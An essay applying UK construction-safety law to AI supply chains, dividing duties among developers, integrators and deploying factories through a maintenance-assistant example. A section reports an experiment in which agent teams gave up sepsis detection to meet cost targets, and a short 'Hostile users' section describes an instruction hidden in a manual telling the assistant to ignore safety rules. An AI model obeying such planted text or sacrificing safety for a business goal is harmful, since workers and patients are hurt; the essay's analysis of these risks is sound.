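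Developers often sell AI as an online service. According to Cobbe and colleagues, providers usually do little to check who their customers are or what they intend to do, and offer smaller customers a standard contract. Some customers then resell the service inside their own products. For example, universities bought exam-monitoring software that contained Amazon's facial recognition. The companies involved and the data they exchange also keep changing, so a map of the supply chain soon goes out of date.

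Companies downstream often know just as little about the models they buy. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) considers a company that must explain its product's predictions but cannot examine the models it bought. It has to base its explanation on those its suppliers provide, and its explanation can become less accurate as the supply chain gets longer. If the warehouse workers asked why they had so many heavy lifts, the integrator might not be able to give them a true answer.

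#### What model makers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their disclosure of 100 kinds of information about their main models. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though some of that fall may come from new questions and the addition of new companies. The companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people used their models and with what effects.

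No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. An integrator therefore cannot tell whether a model scored well because it is capable or because the answers were in its training data. IBM scored 95 on the index, which shows that more openness is possible. The index measures what companies publish, and a large customer may be able to get more information under its contract.

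Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so its documentation may be the only contact between the developer and an integrator. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the website Hugging Face in January 2026:

| What the developer provided | Share of models |
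|---|---|
| A model card, the standard description of a model | 99.6% |
| A licence | 85.0% |
| Sections on safety | 75.2% |
| A policy on acceptable uses | 21.2% |

Many of the safety sections gave only general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing the tests run or the failures found. Developers also rarely explained whether other models had shaped theirs, so a downstream company could inherit a fault without knowing its source. More popular models did not have better documentation. Chae and colleagues measured much of this by counting safety-related keywords, which shows whether a developer mentioned a subject but not whether it said anything useful.

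Integrators particularly need to know what a model is suitable for. *MÖVE* (2026), an assessment of models for the German public sector, found that 97.4% came with no description of the kinds of AI system they suited. Developers preferred to market them as general-purpose tools, which may help sales but leaves integrators to test for themselves whether a model can plan physical work.

These gaps make downstream duties harder to meet. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines how a company could build a recruitment tool on another company's model and show that it met the EU's AI Act. The study was done with software developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The company that builds the tool is responsible for its compliance, but may not be able to get the technical information to prove it. The employer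 may then struggle to oversee the tool, and job applicants bear the consequences. The tool was a simplified example developed with one bank, so the study explains the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

Deployers also need a way to report problems to whichever supplier is best placed to fix them, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023). Otherwise, the developer never hears about faults that it could fix once for everybody.

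### When a component maker should answer for the product

Courts have faced a similar problem with ordinary products. If a company sells a sound valve and another company builds it into a dangerous boiler, it may be unfair to blame the valve maker. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) applies the law on suppliers of components and raw materials to AI. It suggests that courts consider several factors, which fit the warehouse product as follows:

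| Factor | In the warehouse example |
|---|---|
| Each company's expertise | The developer understands the model, while the integrator should understand lifting schedules |
| When a precaution would be most efficient | The integrator can set a lifting limit more easily than the developer can retrain the model |
| Where the product is in use | Warehouse workers can suffer physical injuries, which an office user would not |
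| Whether the supplier should have foreseen the use and its risks | The developer might foresee that customers would schedule work, but perhaps not heavy lifting |
| How much each company contributed to the harm | The developer's part grows if its engineers helped to design the scheduler |

These factors can conflict, so a company could not always predict whether a court would hold it liable. But using them would avoid treating every developer alike, much as CDM 2015 distinguishes catalogue products from purpose-built ones.

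An American court has considered this reasoning in a case that Megan Garcia brought against Google and the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI. Sayidali explains in an article on the case that one question was whether Google could be liable as the maker of a component. The test is whether a supplier substantially participates in integrating its component into the finished product. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*, the court let the claim proceed because of the cloud computing and specialised chips that Google had provided. This was an early ruling and did not establish that Google was liable.

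The law professor Beatriz Botero Arcila proposed a broader scheme in a report that Mozilla (2025) commissioned and summarised. Companies along the supply chain would normally share liability if the injured person could show that the companies were at fault. Courts would help the person by improving access to evidence and, in some cases, shifting the burden of proof to the companies. Stricter liability would apply in some situations. The emphasis on evidence is sensible because an injured worker can see even less of the supply chain than the integrator can.

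### Assigning responsibility task by task

Deciding that both ends of the chain should have duties still leaves open who does what. Researchers at the University of York have developed a way to set this out in diagrams. Ryan, Porter and colleagues, in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, link each person, organisation or AI system to the things it does, decides or fails to do. Each link has a label for the type of responsibility:

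- **Role:** having a task or a moral obligation, such as a duty of care
- **Causal:** contributing to what happened
- **Legal:** being liable to punishment or to pay compensation
- **Moral:** having to justify one's conduct, whether or not one deserves blame

An AI system can have a task and can cause harm, but it can never be morally responsible.

The engineers first draw a diagram of the tasks as planned. They then ask what would happen if each task were late, missing, insufficient or wrong, and redraw the links to show who would be responsible for the result. They can do this before an accident as well as after one.

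Ryan and colleagues applied the method to a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The car's software repeatedly changed how it classified her and lost track of her path each time, so it could not warn the safety driver promptly. The driver was distracted and reacted too late. Uber had carried out an inadequate risk assessment, underestimated how far drivers would come to trust the car, and failed to monitor their attention. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

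The diagram shows how failures by several others increased the burden on the driver, who was the last person able to prevent the crash. The researchers use the term "liability sink" for someone who takes the blame for an AI system's output in this way. A supervisor who must approve hundreds of lifting schedules before a shift could easily become one.

The second example was a tool, still in development, that predicts whether a patient with diabetes will soon have complications such as a heart attack. The training data contained about 20 times as many records from patients in less deprived areas as from patients in more deprived areas. About 15% of the data was missing for the more deprived group, compared with 5% for the other, so the tool was likely to be less accurate for patients in more deprived areas. The diagram showed that nobody was responsible for collecting suitable training data,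 because clinic staff had made the records for ordinary patient care.

Ryan and colleagues therefore added the task of compensating for the bias and gave it to the tool's developer, which had the skills to do it. The developer could not remove the bias completely, so the clinician also needed to know about it in order to question doubtful predictions. This division of duties is sensible because the developer does what only it can do and gives the clinician the information to deal with the rest.

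Nobody has yet formally tested the method with safety engineers in industry or on a real project. It does not measure how much each party contributed to an accident. The researchers also left out general-purpose models used as the main decision-maker in a safety-critical system. They had detailed accident reports for Tempe and direct knowledge of the diabetes tool, but the companies behind the warehouse product may not know all the other companies involved.

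Even a rough diagram could be useful to them. It might show that no company has been assigned to check that the model counts heavy lifts correctly over a whole shift. The developer may have tested the model's arithmetic on short problems, and the integrator may have tested only its own software. Someone would then have to assign the check to one of the two companies and make sure that company had the access and information to do it.

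## Applying the construction roles to an AI system

Suppose an AI developer trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it. An integrator uses the model to build a maintenance assistant, which reads wiring drawings and repair records and answers technicians' questions. A factory buys the assistant, and the integrator loads the factory's drawings into it. A technician who has to replace a motor switches off the supply at the nearest panel and asks whether the circuit is dead. The assistant replies that it is, but two years earlier an electrician had connected a second supply from another panel, and nobody had updated the drawing. The technician touches a live terminal and gets a severe electric shock.

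Any of the three companies could have prevented this. The developer could have trained the model to point out that a drawing cannot show whether a wire is live. The integrator could have programmed the assistant never to call a circuit dead without a reading from a voltage tester. The factory could have corrected the drawing and made sure that technicians tested every circuit before touching it. As the technician's employer, the factory already has a duty under section 2 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, but it is less clear what duties the developer and integrator should have.

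### Earlier proposals to borrow safety law

Lorna Woods, a law professor, and William Perrin took the 1974 Act as their starting point for regulating social media in *Online harm reduction a statutory duty of care and regulator* (2019). They compared social networks to public places such as pubs and parks, where so many things happen that nobody could write a rule for each. They proposed that companies instead have a general duty to take reasonable measures against foreseeable harm, and that an independent regulator judge whether they had done enough. The University of Essex's *Tracking the work of Professor Lorna Woods OBE and colleagues* credits this work with leading to the Online Safety Act 2023.

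Carnegie UK (2022), the foundation that supported Woods and Perrin, later proposed the 1974 Act as the baseline for regulating AI. It had helped draft the 2018 parliamentary question about section 6, and complained that the answer had "languished in obscurity". Using the Act would leave each industry's existing regulator in charge and prevent companies from arguing that AI is too novel for ordinary rules. This is the closest earlier proposal, although it leaves out the coordination duties that the CDM regulations added to the Act.

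Other writers have considered building codes and professional licences as models. PYMNTS's *Proposal Calls for Treating Digital Platform Design Standards Like Physical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a plan for a "building code" under which AI and social media companies would disclose their systems' blueprints to independent inspectors. *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (2022) also mentions building codes as a possible model. According to DataIQ's *Regulate AI architecture says professor*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson suggested that AI designers might need licences, as architects do, and that some products might need inspections, as buildings do.

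None of these papers divides duties among an AI developer, an integrator and a deployer the way CDM 2015 divides them among designers, contractors and clients. The role assignments below are therefore original, and no court or regulator has tested them.

### The AI developer as designer

One way to assign the roles is to treat the AI developer as the designer, the integrator as the contractor that builds from the design, and the factory as the client. Like an architect, the developer makes early choices that affect workers it will never meet. As the designer, it would owe the technician the full duty in regulation 9.

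However, an architect designs a warehouse for a known site and client, whereas the developer trained its model before the factory had ordered anything. The integrator, meanwhile, chose the model and decided which documents the assistant would read and which questions it would answer. A contractor that makes choices like these on a building site becomes a designer, so the integrator would have a designer's duties in any case, and treating the developer as a designer would add a second designer.

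### The AI developer as maker of a standard product

The developer can also be compared to a company that sells ventilation units from a catalogue. The factory is then the client, and the integrator is the designer because it selected the model and fitted it into something else.

The wording of *The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015* supports this version, because someone who designs a product has the designer's duty only if it is "intended for a particular structure". The integrator knew that technicians would rely on the assistant near live wires, while the developer may have known only that a software firm had opened an account.

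*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) makes a similar distinction. A developer who builds a model for one task knows its final use and often works with the customer, but many uses of a general-purpose model are hard or impossible to foresee.

The "particular structure" test would produce different results if the facts changed slightly:

| How the factory gets its assistant | Who the designer would be |
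|---|---|
| The integrator adapts it to this factory's wiring and equipment | The integrator |
| The integrator sells the same assistant to 200 factories without adapting it | The factory, because it selected a standard product |
| The AI developer trains a special version of the model for this factory | The AI developer and the integrator |
| The factory's own engineers build it on the model | The factory |

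The result for the unadapted assistant is unsatisfactory for two reasons. An engineer usually selects the ventilation unit for a building and can judge whether it suits the roof, but a factory that buys software may employ nobody who can judge it. The construction rule also relies on section 6 of the 1974 Act to make manufacturers responsible for their products, and it is uncertain whether that section covers software that runs on a remote server.

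A law for AI would therefore need a different test. A company could count as the designer if it builds or markets a system for a particular kind of work, such as electrical maintenance, even without a particular factory in mind. The integrator would then have the duty whether it had one customer or 200, and so would an AI developer that advertised its model to maintenance teams.

### What would justify a wider duty

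Even with that test, a developer that sold a model for no particular purpose would not be a designer. The main reason to give it some duties anyway is that one correction to the model can protect people in many workplaces.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks. For nearly every risk, the median rating was that developers of general-purpose models were highly or primarily responsible. But the risks were broad categories, such as malicious use, so an expert could hold developers primarily responsible for them and still expect the integrator to deal with a factory's wiring.

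The number of workplaces affects what is reasonably practicable. Suppose 200 factories use the assistant, and workers at each ask it 1,000 times a year whether a circuit is dead. It wrongly answers yes once in every 1,000 times. After a wrong answer, one technician in 20 touches the circuit without testing it, and one shock in 50 is fatal. Over five years, there would be a million questions, 1,000 wrong answers, 50 shocks and one death. HSE values preventing a death at £2,264,000.

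Suppose also that the integrator could remove 99% of the risk by spending £100,000 on a block that stops the assistant from calling a circuit dead without a tester reading. The developer could halve the rate of wrong answers by retraining the model for £3 million. Every figure except HSE's is invented, and the calculation ignores discounting and non-fatal injuries.

| Precaution | Whose safety counts | Benefit over five years | Cost ÷ benefit |
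|---|---|---|---|
| The integrator's block | One factory's technicians | £11,207 | 8.9 |
| The integrator's block | Technicians at all 200 factories | £2,241,360 | 0.04 |
| The developer's retraining | Technicians at all 200 factories | £1,132,000 | 2.7 |
| The developer's retraining, after the integrator has added the block | Technicians at all 200 factories | £11,320 | 265 |

A factory that had to pay for the block alone could argue that the cost was grossly disproportionate, but the integrator could not. With a disproportion factor of 3, the developer would have to retrain the model, unless the integrator had already added the block.

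The developer could use the last result as an excuse to wait for its customers to act, much as Laufer and colleagues' model of weak downstream rules predicts. But the same AI model may be part of hundreds of other products, some of which have no such block. The developer's duty should take the users of all these products into account and focus on faults that matter in many settings, such as a tendency to present guesses about physical dangers as facts.

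The most defensible arrangement therefore gives the integrator the full designer's duty and the developer a narrower one. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) supports a similar approach in EU law, which gives each company in the chain "the share of responsibility it can bear".

### Five duties that could carry over

The table turns five construction duties into specific obligations for the companies in the factory example.

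| Construction duty | What it would require | Who would have the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce risk before passing it on | Prevent the assistant from calling a circuit dead without a tester reading | The integrator |
| | Test the model for confident false statements about physical dangers, and reduce them | The AI developer |
| Supply information with the design | Report how often the model misreads technical drawings, and which kinds it misreads | The AI developer, to the integrator |
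| | Explain that the assistant cannot detect a supply missing from the drawings | The integrator, to the factory |
| Refuse work beyond one's competence | Turn down the contract unless someone on the team understands how to isolate electrical equipment | The integrator, with a check by the factory |
| Act as coordinator by default | Appoint someone to check that the model, the assistant and the factory's procedures are safe together, or do it itself | The factory |
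| Answer for designs made abroad | Ensure that an assistant designed abroad meets British standards | The British company that commissions it or, if there is none, the factory |

#### Reducing the risk and warning about the rest

The duty to reduce risk carries over most easily, because it does not depend on anything specific to buildings. *Trust and Safety* (2021), on robots and other autonomous systems in Australia, notes that Australian law requires engineering measures before reliance on human behaviour. A message telling technicians to test every circuit is the weakest precaution, since someone in a hurry will dismiss it, whereas an engineered block works even if the technician is tired.

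Technicians might bypass a badly designed block by typing in a reading they never took. CITB's *Industry guidance for Designers* (2015) tells designers to discuss maintenance with the people who will do it, because they may have established ways of working. An integrator that talked to technicians might learn that they often leave the tester in the van, and decide to connect the tester to the tablet so that nobody can enter a reading by hand.

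The information duty should cover dangers that the factory's technicians would not expect, such as a second supply that does not appear on the drawing. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" would help them little, just as roofers learn little from being told that they will be working at height. HSE wants design information to arrive well before construction begins, so that contractors can use it in their safety plan. The factory would likewise need the information before rewriting its maintenance procedures.

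#### Refusing the job

Under Regulation 8, a firm must have the skills for its particular role, which is different from licensing everyone in a profession. Sharma (2025) proposes professional status for AI engineers, so that only qualified people could build AI. Warden (2026), in *Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation*, contrasts software engineers with structural engineers, who stamp the plans they approve and are personally responsible if bad design makes a building collapse. California began licensing civil engineers after a dam failure killed around 400 people in 1928.

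A licence in AI would not show that an engineer understood electrical isolation, which this contract requires. *Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?* (2020) proposes a regulated "AI architect" whose certificate a company would need before it could label a product trustworthy. Such a licence could help an employee refuse an impatient manager's request to sign, because signing would lose them their accreditation.

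The refusal duty fits the developer less well, because nobody appoints the developer to work on the factory's assistant, and it may have thousands of customers it knows little about. It could still refuse whole categories of use, for example by forbidding customers to rely on its model for electrical isolation until it had tested the model for that purpose.

#### The factory as coordinator

The factory controls the technicians' work and decides which products to buy, so it is the only company in the example with a relationship to everyone on site. If it appointed nobody to coordinate safety, it would have to do so itself under the default rule.

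British clients often do not realise that they have this role, and factories buying software would probably not realise it either. The designer's duty to check that the client knows its own duties could help, because it would require the integrator to explain the coordinator's role before building anything. Under that duty, the integrator would lose a sale if it stayed silent and the factory later found out, but it would also have a reason to make the role sound easy.

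#### Models and products from abroad

Regulation 10 applies to whoever commissions a design from abroad. If the factory commissions a purpose-built assistant from a firm in Texas, the factory must ensure that the designer's duty is met. But a British integrator that subscribes to an existing American model has not commissioned that model, so a literal copy of the rule would cover the assistant but not the model.

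Extending the rule to the model would close this gap, but a small integrator could find it impossible to meet a duty to "ensure" compliance. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that some small companies selling AI services will lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk. An integrator cannot make a foreign developer retrain a model, but it can choose a model whose developer supplies adequate test results, and refuse to sell products for dangerous work if no developer does. A duty to take such reasonable steps would be more realistic.

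### Whether naming a coordinator helps

There is some experimental evidence on coordination, although it concerns AI systems rather than companies. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents (AI models that carry out tasks by themselves using software tools) with teams of nine, made up of a manager and eight programmers running on the same model.

In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, so they had to decide how much safety to give up. The test data contained 28 cases among 100 patients, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. With the other 73 costing $500 each, the average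 would be $1,445.

Teams usually gave up more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software caught cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. Srinivasan and colleagues then tried changes to the team. The table gives their estimates of how much each arrangement improved on an ordinary team, adjusted for differences between models.

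| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24 |
| A group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) |
| A safety document that the manager writes before dividing up the work | 15 |
| A safety lead | 26 |
| A safety lead and a safety document | 32 |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers. The manager made it responsible for the safety of the complete system and allowed it to change files written by any agent. Making every agent personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, nor did having agents review one another's work or report concerns to the manager.

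Agents in ordinary teams tended to keep to their own part of the job. They were less likely to test the complete system, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage over the team and 76% of the improvement from a safety lead. The safety document seems instead to have made agents more cautious about their own parts.

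The results were less clear in a second programming task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. A safety lead alone helped inconsistently, but combining it with the document was still the most reliable change. In a third task, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead brought Claude Opus 4.1 teams above the level of a single agent. All the models came from Anthropic, and each task deliberately set safety against a business goal.

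An integrator could apply these findings directly if its assistant were a team of agents. Suppose one agent reads the drawings, another checks the repair records and a third writes the instructions. The integrator could make one of them responsible for the whole answer and let it overrule the others.

The study is only suggestive for companies, because its agents shared a workspace and a goal, had no contracts or trade secrets, and did not compete for fees. The safety lead could also rewrite anyone's work, whereas a coordinator at the factory could not rewrite the developer's model. Construction has had named coordinators since 1995, and many of them joined projects late or had too little influence to change a design. This fits the experiment quite well, since the agent that helped could both see the whole system and change it. A factory that names an employee as coordinator should also give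 them the power to stop the assistant from being used.

### Uses and behaviour that nobody can fully predict

An architect designing a warehouse knows what it is for, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list everything that people will do with it. A duty on the developer to remove foreseeable risks might therefore seem impossible to meet or too vague to enforce.

*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024), an essay on American law, points out that a developer can be liable without foreseeing exactly how an injury will happen, so long as it should have foreseen the general nature of the harm. Even if a developer never thought about a motor with two supplies, it could certainly foresee that people would ask about dangerous equipment and act on a confident answer. If a use really is unforeseeable, the construction duty would not cover it either.

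The developer's own records can help show what it knew. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that American product liability law already accepts a company's safety reports and risk analyses as evidence of foreseeability. This could make a cautious lawyer reluctant to let engineers test for problems. An explicit duty to test, like the one in section 6, would remove the advantage of not testing.

A second difficulty is that nobody can work out a model's behaviour from its internal workings as confidently as engineers can calculate the strength of a beam. The Ada Lovelace Institute says that novelty, complexity and constant change make it difficult even to specify an AI model's features precisely. Choi doubts that this would excuse a developer, who would probably still be responsible for releasing a volatile system without proper controls.

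Timber varies in strength from one piece to the next, so builders have long tested samples and left a margin for error. Developers and integrators can likewise measure how often a model fails without knowing why. Srinivasan and colleagues did this by running each arrangement about 30 times. But their results show how poorly a test on one task can predict performance on another. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, at 59 points, and the smallest on the news task, at 3. A developer that had tested only single agents would not have known about either gap.

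The developer's tests are therefore useful but cannot replace the integrator's. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) proposes separate safety arguments for a general-purpose model and for a system with a specific purpose, each with its own evidence. For the factory, the developer would supply the model's test results on reading technical drawings, and the integrator would test complete answers about live circuits. Neither set of tests can cover every question, so the integrator should put the block in ordinary software outside the model.

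The limit to what is reasonably practicable also helps here, because it means developers do not have to produce a perfect model. *What's my role?* (2024), which discusses British safety law, argues that it would be unreasonable to hold someone liable if they had evidently followed good practice. However, there is still little agreed good practice for general-purpose models. Choi suggests that, while methods are changing so fast, AI developers should be judged by the customs of their profession, as American courts judge doctors. That would give developers more certainty but would also excuse a bad practice that they all shared. The Court of Appeal's warning in the Luton Airport case about a "race to the bottom" applies to AI developers too.

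### Hostile users

Construction designers plan mainly for people who are careless or in a hurry. An AI system also has to withstand people who want it to fail. For example, someone might hide an instruction to ignore the factory's safety rules in an equipment manual that the assistant reads.

An attacker's involvement does not necessarily excuse the developer. Choi notes that American courts have sometimes treated hijackers as reasonably foreseeable. The developer could train the model to resist hidden instructions, and the integrator could control who adds documents to the assistant. The block would work no matter who had fooled the model, unless the attacker could also tamper with the tester readings.

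A developer has a better defence if someone else has retrained the model and it now behaves very differently. CDM 2015 would treat whoever modified the design as a designer, and the same rule could apply to a company that removes a model's safeguards. The rule would do little to stop criminals, who would ignore it. Before making a model available to download, the developer would have to consider whether it could help someone cause a disaster once its safeguards were removed.

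### Updates and projects that never end

A developer may replace a model many times after the factory starts using it. In Choi's view, product liability law fits things that are final when the manufacturer releases them, and could encourage AI companies to disclaim responsibility for what happens afterwards.

The construction duty deals with this quite well, because it applies to modified designs as well as new ones. Each new version of the model would count as a modification. The developer would have to test it and describe the changes, and the integrator would have to repeat its own tests before technicians used it. To give the integrator time to do this, the developer should give notice and keep the old version running for a reasonable period, unless the old version is dangerous.

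Testing every new version would be expensive if updates were frequent, and companies would be tempted to skip tests after small changes. In evidence to a parliamentary committee about AI in warehouses, Carnegie UK (2022) suggested asking what risk assessments companies carry out for rapid software releases. An Amazon representative had twice told the committee about improving processes "on the fly". The integrator could keep a standard set of wiring questions and run it automatically on every new version, which would cost much less than starting again.

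CDM roles also end with the construction project, but an assistant can become dangerous later even if nobody updates it. An electrician may rewire a panel, or new technicians may trust the assistant more than their predecessors did. Someone therefore has to remain responsible while the system is in use. The factory is the obvious choice because it controls the workplace, much as an accountable person looks after a tower block under the rules introduced after Grenfell. The factory would report wrong answers to the integrator, which would report faults in the model to the developer. For serious risks discovered later, section 6's duty to send revised information is a better model than CDM 2015.

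### No client above the whole chain

A construction client pays for the project and can tell the architect to change the design. No single customer commissions a general-purpose model, because the developer trains it at its own expense and sells it to many customers. A factory that objects to the model's behaviour can do little except switch to another supplier.

The factory could still be a useful client for its own project, which is to choose the assistant, adapt it and change how technicians work. It can reject a product, require tests in the contract and delay the launch. Those powers cover much of the risk in this example, but they do not extend to how the developer trains its models.

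Customers could gain some influence by acting together, as the clients on a shared construction project can. Factories that buy the same assistant have separate projects, but a trade association could commission one set of tests for them all and negotiate with the developer on their behalf. For models that could cause severe harm, customers' influence would not be enough, and a regulator would have to step in. Lawmakers reached a similar conclusion about tall residential buildings when they required official approval before construction.

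### Harm to strangers

The designer's duty in CDM 2015 protects a limited list of people, mainly workers. An equivalent list for AI would easily include the technician. It might not include a delivery driver injured by a machine because the assistant gave the wrong advice about restarting it, and it certainly would not include a person on another continent whose hospital is attacked by the same model.

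Choi says that some American courts might decide that developers owe no duty of care to distant victims they could not have foreseen when they released the model. Woods and Perrin proposed solving a similar problem with social media by writing the duty into a statute, which can specify the kinds of harm it covers without requiring victims to prove a close relationship with the company. British law already imposes a broad duty of this kind in section 3 of the 1974 Act.

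The best solution for the integrator is a duty as broad as section 3, protecting anyone the assistant could foreseeably injure, including the driver. The same wording could apply to the developer, limited to the model's general faults. But section 3 concerns health and safety, so it would not cover a model that emptied strangers' bank accounts or stole their data. Extending the duty to those losses would require a new way to decide what is reasonably practicable, because HSE's values for deaths and injuries could not be used to price them.
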